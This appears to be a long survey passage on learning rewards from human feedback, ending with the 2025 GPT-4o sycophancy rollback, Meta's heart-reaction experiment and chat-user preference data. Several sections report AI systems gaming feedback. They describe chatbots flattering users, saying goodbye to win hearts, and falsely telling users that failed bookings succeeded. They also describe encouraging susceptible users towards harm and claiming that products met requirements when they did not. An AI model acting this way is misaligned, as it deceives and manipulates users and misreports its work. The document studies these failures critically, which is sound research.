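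Annotators and end users could therefore disagree even if they want the same thing. For example, a clip of the fast handover might stop just before the user takes the cup. A person who judges by partial return gives credit for the time saved. Someone who judges by regret may prefer the slow clip, because the fast arm has left the user little time to close her fingers. A developer who sees only which clip each person chose could wrongly conclude that they want different things.

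### Three ways to change people's answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a delivery game much like the example. Subjects earned 50 points for arriving and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Other moves lost them 1 or 2 points depending on the road, plus another point for a roadblock, while a coin added a point. Every subject learned these values and practised driving the van before comparing clips, most of them three moves long. The researchers knew what reward the subjects were meant to have in mind, so they could check whether a learning algorithm recovered it from the choices alone.

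One experiment tested how much people's answers could change. It showed 39 people each clip's partial return and 43 people each clip's regret, while a control group of 42 saw only the clips. Nobody told the subjects to use the numbers. A developer could not do this in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the reward that the developer is trying to learn.

Another experiment, with ten subjects in each group, trained people to calculate the quantity themselves. They practiced on sample clips and received corrections. They then judged six practice pairs unaided, learned the rule, and judged six more with feedback. Next, they were warned how not to choose. For partial return, this included being told to ignore whether the van looked likely to score more later. After six final practice pairs, they judged 50 pairs on a new map without feedback. The session took about half an hour,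 roughly twice as long as one without the training.

The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while people trained in partial return answered "which path has the highest score so far?" We therefore can't tell the effect of the training from the effect of the wording. Answering the second question also takes a calculation rather than a preference.

A follow-up used the same training but then asked people about a different game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth. Another experiment, with nine people per group, dropped the training and changed only the question. The researchers asked one group which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage partial return, and another which path reflected "better decision-making", to encourage regret.

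The table shows the share of answers that each rule predicted correctly, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to steer towards that rule.

| Intervention | Answers matching partial return | Answers matching regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
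| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers worked for both rules, and so did training. Regret training did not carry over to the spaceship game, perhaps because the training was tiring. Subjects trained in regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained in partial return, and rated their skill at the calculation 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the partial return group. Rewording the question had a clear effect only for partial return. When the researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, neither of the two reworded questions had a significant effect in the intended direction.

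These groups were small, and the statistical tests treated each answer as independent although the same ten people had given 50 each. The p-values therefore overstate how certain it is that other people would respond the same way. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test or preferred a clip that ended in a sheep. This removed 33 of 60 people from the question experiment. In the training experiment, it removed nine of 19 from the control group but only one of 11 from the group trained in regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

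### What happened to the learned reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then fitted rewards to the answers and trained policies on those rewards. They counted a policy as near-optimal if its score was more than 90% of the way from the score of random driving to the best possible score. Displaying the numbers produced near-optimal policies more often at nearly every dataset size. Regret training did too, even in the spaceship game, where it had not measurably changed the answers. Both reworded questions had the same effect in the ordinary delivery game.

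Training in partial return was the exception. People followed the rule, but in the delivery game the rewards fitted to their answers often produced poor driving, probably because the formula uses only the difference between two clips' totals. If the reward for every move rises by 2 points, the totals of two three-move clips both rise by 6, and the difference stays the same. The choices therefore fit equally well whether each move loses 1 point or earns 1 point. If each move earns a point, the van can keep adding to its total by never arriving.

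Pairs of clips that end at different times can distinguish between rewards that differ by such a shift, because the shorter clip gains less from it. Random selection had produced too few of these pairs. When the researchers added 50 of them, labelled by computer using the true reward, the policies improved. Even with perfectly trained annotators, a developer could therefore learn a bad reward if the clips were poorly chosen.

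### Less noise or a different standard

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change only how a person expresses her reward, not the reward itself. There is a good argument for this. Telling people to write the day before the month on a form doesn't change their birthdays, but it keeps the dates from being misread. Likewise, if the developer's formula treats every choice as a comparison of points collected, a person who knows this can express her reward in a way that the formula will interpret correctly.

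The results for partial return fit that description less well. Untrained people's choices matched regret 69% of the time and partial return 54%. After partial-return training, the regret model described people's answers worse than it described the control group's. Better knowledge of the game's scores should have brought answers closer to both rules, so the training seems to have replaced one way of judging with another.

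Subjects rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). People trained in regret averaged 6.3, and people trained in partial return averaged 4.2. Regret training mostly made people more consistent in applying a standard they accepted, while partial-return training often had them apply one they did not accept.

It may still be worth asking people to answer by partial return, even if they would not have chosen that rule. Partial return is simpler to compute, and a reward fitted to it could serve them well if they understand the rule and the clips are suitable. The experiments support this only where the researchers gave everyone a reward in advance. In the delivery game, a trainer can mark a practice answer wrong because the points are known. Nobody has a list of points for a comfortable handover, so a trainer who corrects a user's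 choice there may be treating what she wants as a mistake.

This matters more for some judges than others. In Coyne's terms, annotators who extend the developer's view have no standard of their own for training to replace. InstructGPT's labellers were in that position. If end users are consulted because they have a right to decide, the developer can explain how it will interpret their answers, but it would take back part of the decision if it marked those answers wrong. Training can also help people notice more without prescribing what they should want, as years of practice do for clinicians.

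### Mistaken beliefs about the world

A person can apply the right rule and still answer from a false belief. Suppose an elf can reach a cookie by a short plan of six moves, one of them beside a hole, or by a long plan of ten moves away from the edge. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the cookie earns 10 and falling in loses 100. If the ground is firm, the short plan scores 4 and the long one 0. Someone who believes the elf has a one-in-three chance of slipping expects to lose about 33 points at the edge, so she chooses the long plan. A formula that assumes she knows the ground is firm can account for her choice only by changing the reward, for example by adding a penalty for squares near holes, and that penalty would remain after she learned the truth.

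Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested the first half of this account with such a game. They recruited 211 people, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned each one a picture of the ground (grass or ice) and a text. One text described stable ground with safe edges, and the other described slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs. The elf's goal was always to reach the cookie without falling. Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip, then gave feedback in three games. They chose between two plans in the first, dragged a plan into a new shape in the second, and placed obstacles to stop the elf and make it replan in the third.

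With the grassy picture, the reassuring text lowered ratings of the danger by 1.33 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary). People who rated the danger one standard deviation lower gave feedback 0.45 standard deviations closer to the plans that suit firm ground. Multiplying the two gives about 0.59, the part of the text's effect on feedback that came from changing people's beliefs about the danger. With the icy picture, this part was 0.33. The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so a developer would probably not avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

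Beliefs explain only part of the change. The text also had an effect of 0.48 standard deviations on grass and 0.66 on ice that the danger ratings did not account for. Some participants may have chosen the plan they thought the text favored, although the researchers described the ground and avoided telling anyone which plan to choose. The elf never carried out a plan, so no participant's belief was strictly true or false. Shaheen and colleagues also did not fit a reward. They rely on earlier work by Gong and Zhang for the claim that false beliefs end up in the reward. That work showed that an algorithm that ignores such beliefs can infer the opposite of what someone wants.

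The remedy here is to give people facts without replacing the standard they judge by. Developers can brief annotators on how a robot behaves more easily than they can brief every customer. But a customer may know that her kitchen floor is slippery after mopping, which no annotator would know.

### Mistaken beliefs about the machine

People also need some idea of how well the machine will perform. The regret model compares each action with perfect behavior, but a judge may expect the machine to do much worse than that. For example, a short road along a cliff is a good choice only for a car that never swerves. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) therefore replace the best obtainable values in the regret formula, *V*\* and *Q*\*, with the values that the judge expects this machine to achieve.

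To test whether such expectations affect real answers, the researchers showed people clips from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal driving clips. One clip in each pair was faster but left less room for error, such as overtaking a slow car instead of waiting behind it.

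Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers analysed 46 from each of the three groups. They used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015), but the difference was small. If one person is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the probability that the person who saw the crash is the more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other person is. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

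Dandekar and colleagues examined the consequences with simulated judges, in a grid where reaching the goal earned 200 points and entering either of two cliff squares lost 200. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and the judge had a belief about how large that share was. The table shows the average score after training.

| Judge's belief about random moves | Agent makes none | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
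|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief about how often the agent moved at random gave the best result in three of the four columns. The agent with 10% random moves did better when the judge thought it made none. In this grid, underestimating a capable agent did more damage than overestimating a poor one. The result fell by more than 6 points when the judge believed that a perfect agent moved at random 30% of the time, and by about 1 point when the judge believed that a half-random agent was perfect.

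Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling judges about a machine's known limits, or showing them fresh clips as its training progresses. It would help judges to know how the machine will behave after training, but nobody knows that when the judging begins. A developer that shows only its best clips could also make people more willing to accept risky behaviour. End users are open to the same influence, since news of a single crash may affect them as the introductory video affected the judges.

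### The view from which people judge

Answers depend on how people view the options as well as on written instructions. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) had 31 people compare routes that a wheeled robot took past a person. Everyone judged the same 25 pairs three times, in random order, once through a virtual-reality headset, once on a screen from above, and once on a screen from the position of the person being passed. This produced 2,325 answers.

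People gave the same answer in the headset and in the on-screen view from above 69.2% of the time, compared with 68.6% for the headset and the first-person screen view, and 67.0% for the two screen views. de Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences change with the interface. But nobody judged a pair twice in the same view, so ordinary inconsistency, which PRISM's participants also showed, could account for much of the disagreement. A person who gave her settled answer 81% of the time, whatever the view, would agree with herself on 69% of pairs (0.81² + 0.19²). Answers in the two screen views also matched each other no more often than answers in either one matched those in the headset.

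The direction of the changes is better evidence that the view matters. When people gave different answers in the headset and on a screen, their screen answers tended to favour shorter, straighter routes, some of which passed closer to the person. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, but the robots they trained showed a similar pattern. The policy trained on headset answers kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 metres from the person, compared with 1.20 for the policy trained on answers from an overhead view and 1.28 for the one trained on answers from first-person video. The first-person video policy also took longer than the headset policy, at 11.0 seconds per trip against 9.6. The developers' original reward carried 80% of the weight in training, which limited how much the preferences could change the robot's behaviour.

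The headset puts an annotator roughly where an affected third party would stand. Watching from above makes it easier to see that a route is efficient but harder to feel that a robot is too close, much as video didn't show the forces in the joints of the simulated robots in 2017. If an annotator and a bystander give different answers because of their viewpoints, a better view could lead them to agree without either changing their standards.

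### Explaining the question

A developer can also tell people what it hopes to learn from their answers. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tried this in *Asking Smarter Questions* with a simulated robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. The arm had already learned from examples, but the examples gave no reliable information about one feature, such as the distance to a laptop. In the explained version, the instructions for each set of questions added that the robot was uncertain about this feature and asked people to focus on it.

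Twelve people each completed four versions of the task, with and without the explanation and with and without a statistical correction that discarded what the arm had wrongly learned about the neglected feature. After ten questions, both the explanation and the correction had significantly improved the learned reward, and each worked better when combined with the other. The explanation also made the questions easier to answer. Without the correction, it reduced the average workload score from 24.7 to 17.6 out of 100.

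As in the delivery game, participants received their objectives in advance: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. The study shows that explanations helped people convey a reward they were given, but leaves open whether the same is true of their own. One participant said the robot was easier to teach once she knew what it was unclear about. Another preferred to balance the features herself, and a third did not know how much priority to give the feature in the explanation. All 12 participants ranked the four versions and showed no significant preference for having an explanation.

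The instruction also changes how the algorithm reads an answer. Merker and colleagues give each feature *l* an attention weight β<sub>l</sub>, so that

$$P(A \succ B) = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_l \beta_l\, w_l\, \big[\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B)\big]\Big)$$

where φ<sub>l</sub> measures the feature in each clip and *w*<sub>l</sub> is how much the person cares about it. After an explanation, they set β to zero for every feature that the explanation did not name. Suppose the robot asks about the laptop, and the clip that stays farther from it also tilts the mug. A person who rejects that clip because the coffee might spill has given a sensible answer. With the mug's weight at zero, however, the formula counts her choice as a wish to have hot coffee closer to the laptop.

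Even when a person follows the instruction, their answers don't show how to trade off the laptop against the mug. In simulations with one neglected feature, explained questions improved the reward quickly at first, but the reward then got worse as people gave more answers about that feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction once the robot has learned the missing feature, so that people can weigh everything at once in later questions.

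## ChatGPT in April 2025: users' thumbs-up ratings as a reward

ChatGPT's users can click a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down under any answer, without training or instructions on what to reward. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings as an extra reward in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the updated chatbot was noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them to excess. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

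### A warning before the release

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs ratings, along with fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of users across conversations. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not explain what the primary signal was or whose judgments went into it.

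The update did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users. These users seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side and how much they used the chatbot. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that they were also more likely to come back every day.

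Some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who knew the company's Model Spec well, thought the new version "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers were mostly worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both of them trained testers disliked a version that users had approved. OpenAI went with the users' judgment and later described this as "the wrong call".

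OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

By then, users were complaining too. One had mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT had replied that it "has potential". Neither the people who complained online nor the people who click on thumbs are a random sample, so it is hard to know what most users thought. Still, the testers had been vaguely uneasy before the complaints, which the A/B test had given no reason to expect.

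### What a click records

Most people never rate an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot give a heart, the equivalent of an enthusiastic thumbs-up, to about 0.1% of its messages. The few who click can easily misrepresent the rest. Suppose 1,000 people receive a gushing answer. A hundred love it, and one in ten of them clicks thumbs-up. The other 900 find it slightly irritating, and one in a hundred of them clicks thumbs-down. The company receives ten thumbs-up and nine thumbs-down, even though 90% of readers disliked the answer.

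A user also rates one answer at a time, whereas a labeller can compare two. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering review of her business plan has not seen the candid review she could have had instead. She may not even be rating the review. At Meta, people often used hearts to end a conversation on a friendly note.

Users usually rate an answer before they have acted on it. Someone who asks about a business plan may not find out for a year whether it was any good, so she can only rate how well she expects it to go, and the answer itself influences that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) identify this as the root of the problem. A chatbot can get a better rating by giving better advice or by making the user more optimistic about bad advice, and a reward based on immediate ratings does not distinguish between the two.

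Training then magnifies the difference, as it did with the robot arm's handovers. In an invented example, a primary reward model scores the candid review 0.5 higher than the flattering one, while a reward model fitted to thumbs ratings scores the flattering one 1 higher. If the ratings have weight *w*, the candid review leads by 0.5 − *w*. With β at 0.2 and a chatbot that starts out equally likely to give either review, the trained odds are

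$$\frac{\pi(\text{candid})}{\pi(\text{flattering})} = e^{(0.5 - w)/0.2}$$

Without the ratings, the chatbot favours candid answers over flattering ones by 12 to 1. Giving the ratings a weight of 0.3 lowers this to 2.7 to 1, so a developer who tests this change alone may see nothing alarming. If a second change to the training also favoured pleasing answers by 0.3, it would look just as harmless alone, but with both changes the chatbot would favour flattery by 1.6 to 1. OpenAI's early assessment was similarly that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

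### Why the ratings may not be the whole cause

OpenAI released several changes together and did not publish a separate measurement of each, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams at OpenAI concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In its more tentative public explanation, OpenAI said that memory can also make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

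There are two further reasons for caution. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, describes thumbs ratings as part of how the company ordinarily shapes its models, so it is unclear how much the new signal added. ChatGPT was also sycophantic before the April update. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version that the company had just restored.

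### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues, who work at Meta, ran the kind of experiment that OpenAI's case lacks, changing only the weight on users' reactions. They began by fitting a reward model to a million answers, a tenth of which had received a heart. There were no pairs to compare, so the model estimated the chance of a heart from one answer's score:

$$P(\text{heart} \mid x, y) = \mathrm{logistic}\big(r(x, y)\big)$$

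Any answer without a heart counted as a negative example, so a useful answer that the reader closed without reacting got the same label as one she hated. The lack of paired answers was a smaller problem. When the researchers split an existing set of preference pairs and trained on the separate answers, accuracy fell by only 3%.

They then trained three versions of a chatbot. Each was trained with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both fitted to annotators' judgments. The versions differed in how much weight their training gave to hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to a version and collected at least a million prompts for each.

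| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users gave more hearts as the weight rose, while the score learned from annotators fell. The 28% increase in hearts was small in absolute terms, from 100 per 100,000 messages to 128. Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. The larger drop was a modest 0.25 points. If two answers differed by that much, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that annotators prefer the more helpful one 56% of the time.

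Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because people often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant chat. Training on hearts exploited this pattern by making the chatbot say goodbye more often, whether or not the user was leaving. In one case, it answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. The versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where an agreeable tone matters a lot. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals.

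Because one person may have sent many prompts, the 9.7% increase is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, while the 28% increase is probably reliable. The experiment also does not show whether users were better off. Meta had chosen hearts partly because people who gave them more freely on their first day were more likely to stay. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But someone who enjoys a chatbot is likely both to give hearts and to return, so this correlation does not show that training for hearts makes people stay, much less that staying is good for them.

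### Exploiting the most susceptible users

Some months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far this process could go. Trying it on real people would have been unethical, so the researchers had a language model play the users and rate each conversation. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained a chatbot on them, and repeated the cycle with new conversations. The chatbot was usually Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training.

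In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and could not see the tool, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about temptations such as drugs, gambling or theft and rewarded the chatbot for approving, so it learned to encourage them.

The researchers then changed the second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and continued to give everyone else sound advice. It could tell them apart because each conversation came with notes on the user's character, which described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent. In a variant where half the users were susceptible and differed from the others only in their favourite colour, the chatbot learned to identify them by that colour.

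This is a serious argument for annotators, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, especially to a chatbot with a memory. Williams and colleagues note that annotators lose this protection if they chat with the model themselves.

The remedies they tried were unreliable. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change.

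However, the researchers created the susceptible users themselves and admit that some settings were unrealistic. The study shows what training can find if such users exist, but not how common they are.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, later used AI classifiers to examine more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs or in which the person left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude, for example by asking it to script every message to a romantic partner. These conversations received a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their own values, often with regret. But it was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because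 they did not know it was false. We cannot tell from the data how the same users would have rated a different answer.

### Annotators like flattery too

Replacing users with annotators would not remove the problem if annotators also reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people rated AI replies. In one, 804 people read about a personal conflict in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then saw an AI reply that sided with either the writer or the community. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than the non-sycophantic ones.

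People therefore seem to favour flattery even when it is meant for someone else. The first group is only a rough stand-in for annotators, because the researchers asked them to answer questions about the conflict as if they were the writer and did not tell them to mark flattery down. A developer can give annotators that instruction but has no comparable way to instruct millions of users. This is probably the strongest advantage of annotators here, but it depends on the developer anticipating the fault. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the company had no release test for it.

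A reward model that does not share users' preference for such answers may still not make them less common. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 artificial prompts, they generated up to 32 answers and selected the one the reward model scored highest. Selecting from more answers did not substantially change how often the selected answer took over a decision or judgment that belonged to the user.

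Flattery can also affect third parties. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received sycophantic replies were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict in the first experiment, and 10% less willing in the second. The other person in the quarrel is also harmed but cannot rate the reply. Annotators can follow an instruction to consider that person, but a user who has just heard that she was right has little reason to.

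### Asking again later

If users rate answers too early, a developer could ask them later. Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping chatbot. A language model played the customer and compared the chatbot's answers, either straight after the conversation or after learning how the purchase had turned out. The researchers trained one chatbot on each kind of judgment and had 100 people use each one. Every shopper had a requirement to meet, such as a television with 8K resolution.

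| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Shoppers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so an A/B test based on them would have missed the difference. The first chatbot had learned to claim that products met requirements when they did not.

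This remedy works well when the outcome is a fact that the user will discover, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. There is no such check on whether someone was right to leave her husband, and the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs might be just as satisfied a year later. The choice of long-term measure also matters. The sycophantic version of ChatGPT did better than its rivals at bringing people back each day, so rewarding return visits could have made the problem worse.

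### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy to its release tests and planned an early trial phase for users who volunteer. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and change how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI reported that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it gave no details. It still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to things they find useful.

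GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that month, was much less sycophantic. According to OpenAI's figures, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test (lower is better), compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that by October the company had also added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

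Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly".

That choice gives users a kind of control that the thumbs ratings did not. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI had treated the ratings as evidence, and it later wrote that interpreting them correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". A person who picks a friendly chatbot knows what she is choosing, and her choice mainly affects her own conversations. But when she clicks thumbs-up, she may be helping to train the default model, which 500 million people used each week at the time of the April update.

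## Chat users as a source of preference data: side-by-side choices and follow-up messages

Besides thumbs ratings, developers have two ways to learn from people who use a chatbot for their own purposes. They can show a user two answers to her question and ask her to pick one, or they can check her next message for signs that the last answer pleased or annoyed her. In both cases the user judges answers to her own question, but the developer decides which judgments to trust.

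### Picking one of two answers

ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers side by side and asks which she prefers. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) calls this comparison mode. Her choice yields the same kind of preference pair that hired annotators produce, but she also wrote the prompt. She knows what she meant by it, whereas InstructGPT's labellers had to guess, and she may know the subject better than they would.

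A chat user choosing between two responses came for help, and she gains nothing by choosing carefully. A company can check hired annotators by slipping in questions with known answers or asking the same question twice. Neither check works well with users, because the company doesn't control what they ask and can't require them to judge a pair again.

Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. A careful user should pick the stronger model's answer more often than not, while someone who clicks at random will pick it half the time. If μ is how often careful judges prefer the stronger model, and η<sub>j</sub> is the attentiveness of user *j* on a scale from 0 to 1, then

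$$P(\text{user } j \text{ picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose attentive users pick the stronger model 80% of the time (μ = 80%), and half of all users are attentive while the other half click at random. Each time a user picks the stronger model, the odds that she is attentive are multiplied by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Each time she picks the weaker one, they are multiplied by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. A user who picks the stronger model in eight comparisons out of ten has odds of 1.6<sup>8</sup> × 0.4<sup>2</sup>, or 6.9 to 1, which is an 87% probability of being attentive. For a user who picks it five times out of ten, the probability is 10%. If the company keeps only users it is 95% sure about, Cai and Li's example threshold, even the first user needs a longer record, such as sixteen out of twenty, which would raise her probability to 98%.

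A real company would not know in advance how many of its users are attentive. Cai and Li estimate this with expectation-maximisation, a standard method that starts from a guess about the mix of users and calculates each user's probability of being attentive, as above. It then re-estimates the mix from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Cai and Li prove that with enough users and comparisons the estimates approach the true values, provided that μ is known and the same for everyone.

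The company has to get μ, the rate at which a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, from a source other than the user's choices. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 60%, or one-fifth attentive with μ at 100%, and her choices would look the same either way. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons. The experts' judgments would then set the standard for what a careful user is supposed to prefer.

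### What the filter gained

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, each with 50 comparisons. An existing reward model made the attentive choices, and a random number generator made the careless ones. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, by direct preference optimisation, either on every label or only on labels from the 80% of users whom the method ranked most attentive.

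With one set of prompts, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67% under one assumed mix of users, and from 58% to 64% under another. With a second set of prompts, it rose from 67% to 73% under the first mix and from 67% to 68% under the second. When the same model wrote both answers, filtering did not raise the win rate, although training on only the users who were actually attentive would have raised it from 59% to 67%. The method therefore depends on the two answers differing in quality, so the company has to regularly show users an answer from a model it knows to be worse.

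Because Cai and Li used the same reward model throughout, the gains show that the filter can recover one known set of preferences from noisy data, but real users don't all have the same preferences.

### Careful users who prefer the weaker model

Suppose a user likes short answers, and the weaker model writes them. If she picks that model seven times out of ten, the odds in the example above become 149 to 1 that she is clicking at random. If she goes on to pick it in 70 of 100 comparisons, she is plainly not clicking at random, since a fair coin would produce such a lopsided result only about once in 25,000 tries. But the formula doesn't allow attentiveness below zero, so no value describes her. The filter gives her the lowest possible rating and discards all her labels.

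This could distort the reward considerably. Suppose every user is careful, but 70% of them pick the stronger model's long answers nine times out of ten, and the other 30% pick them two times out of ten. Overall, users pick the long answers 69% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.80. If the filter removes the minority as inattentive, the figure rises to 90% and the gap to 2.20, before training magnifies it further.

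The simulations could not reveal this problem because they used a single reward model to generate every attentive user's preferences. Cai and Li accept that μ can vary, and suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account. That should work when users ask about different things, but if their tastes differ, the company needs a separate μ for each group, and its experts would have to know what each group wants. A simpler fix would be to keep anyone whose record differs clearly from 50-50 in either direction. This would keep the user who likes short answers, but also anyone who picks bad answers on purpose.

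If a careful user happens to prefer each model half the time, her choices alone can't distinguish her from someone choosing at random, but her behaviour on the page might. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, had 59 crowdworkers ask chatbots questions on topics they had picked, while a website tracked their mouse movements and, through their webcams, their gaze. Some read steadily to the end, and others barely read the answers. A company could use such records to identify people who choose without reading, and it wouldn't have to assume anything about what a careful reader prefers.

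### Turning follow-up messages into grades

A user who replies "I asked for Python, not C++" has explained what went wrong without being asked for a rating. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on such replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. WildChat users received free access to the models in exchange for sharing their logs (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*).

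In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% showed no clear reaction to the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, sort the messages into five categories. They dropped the neutral ones and gave the rest grades:

| Grade | Category | Example of a follow-up message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explicit rejection | "This is wrong." |
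| 2 | Error correction | "You forgot to mention the limitations." |
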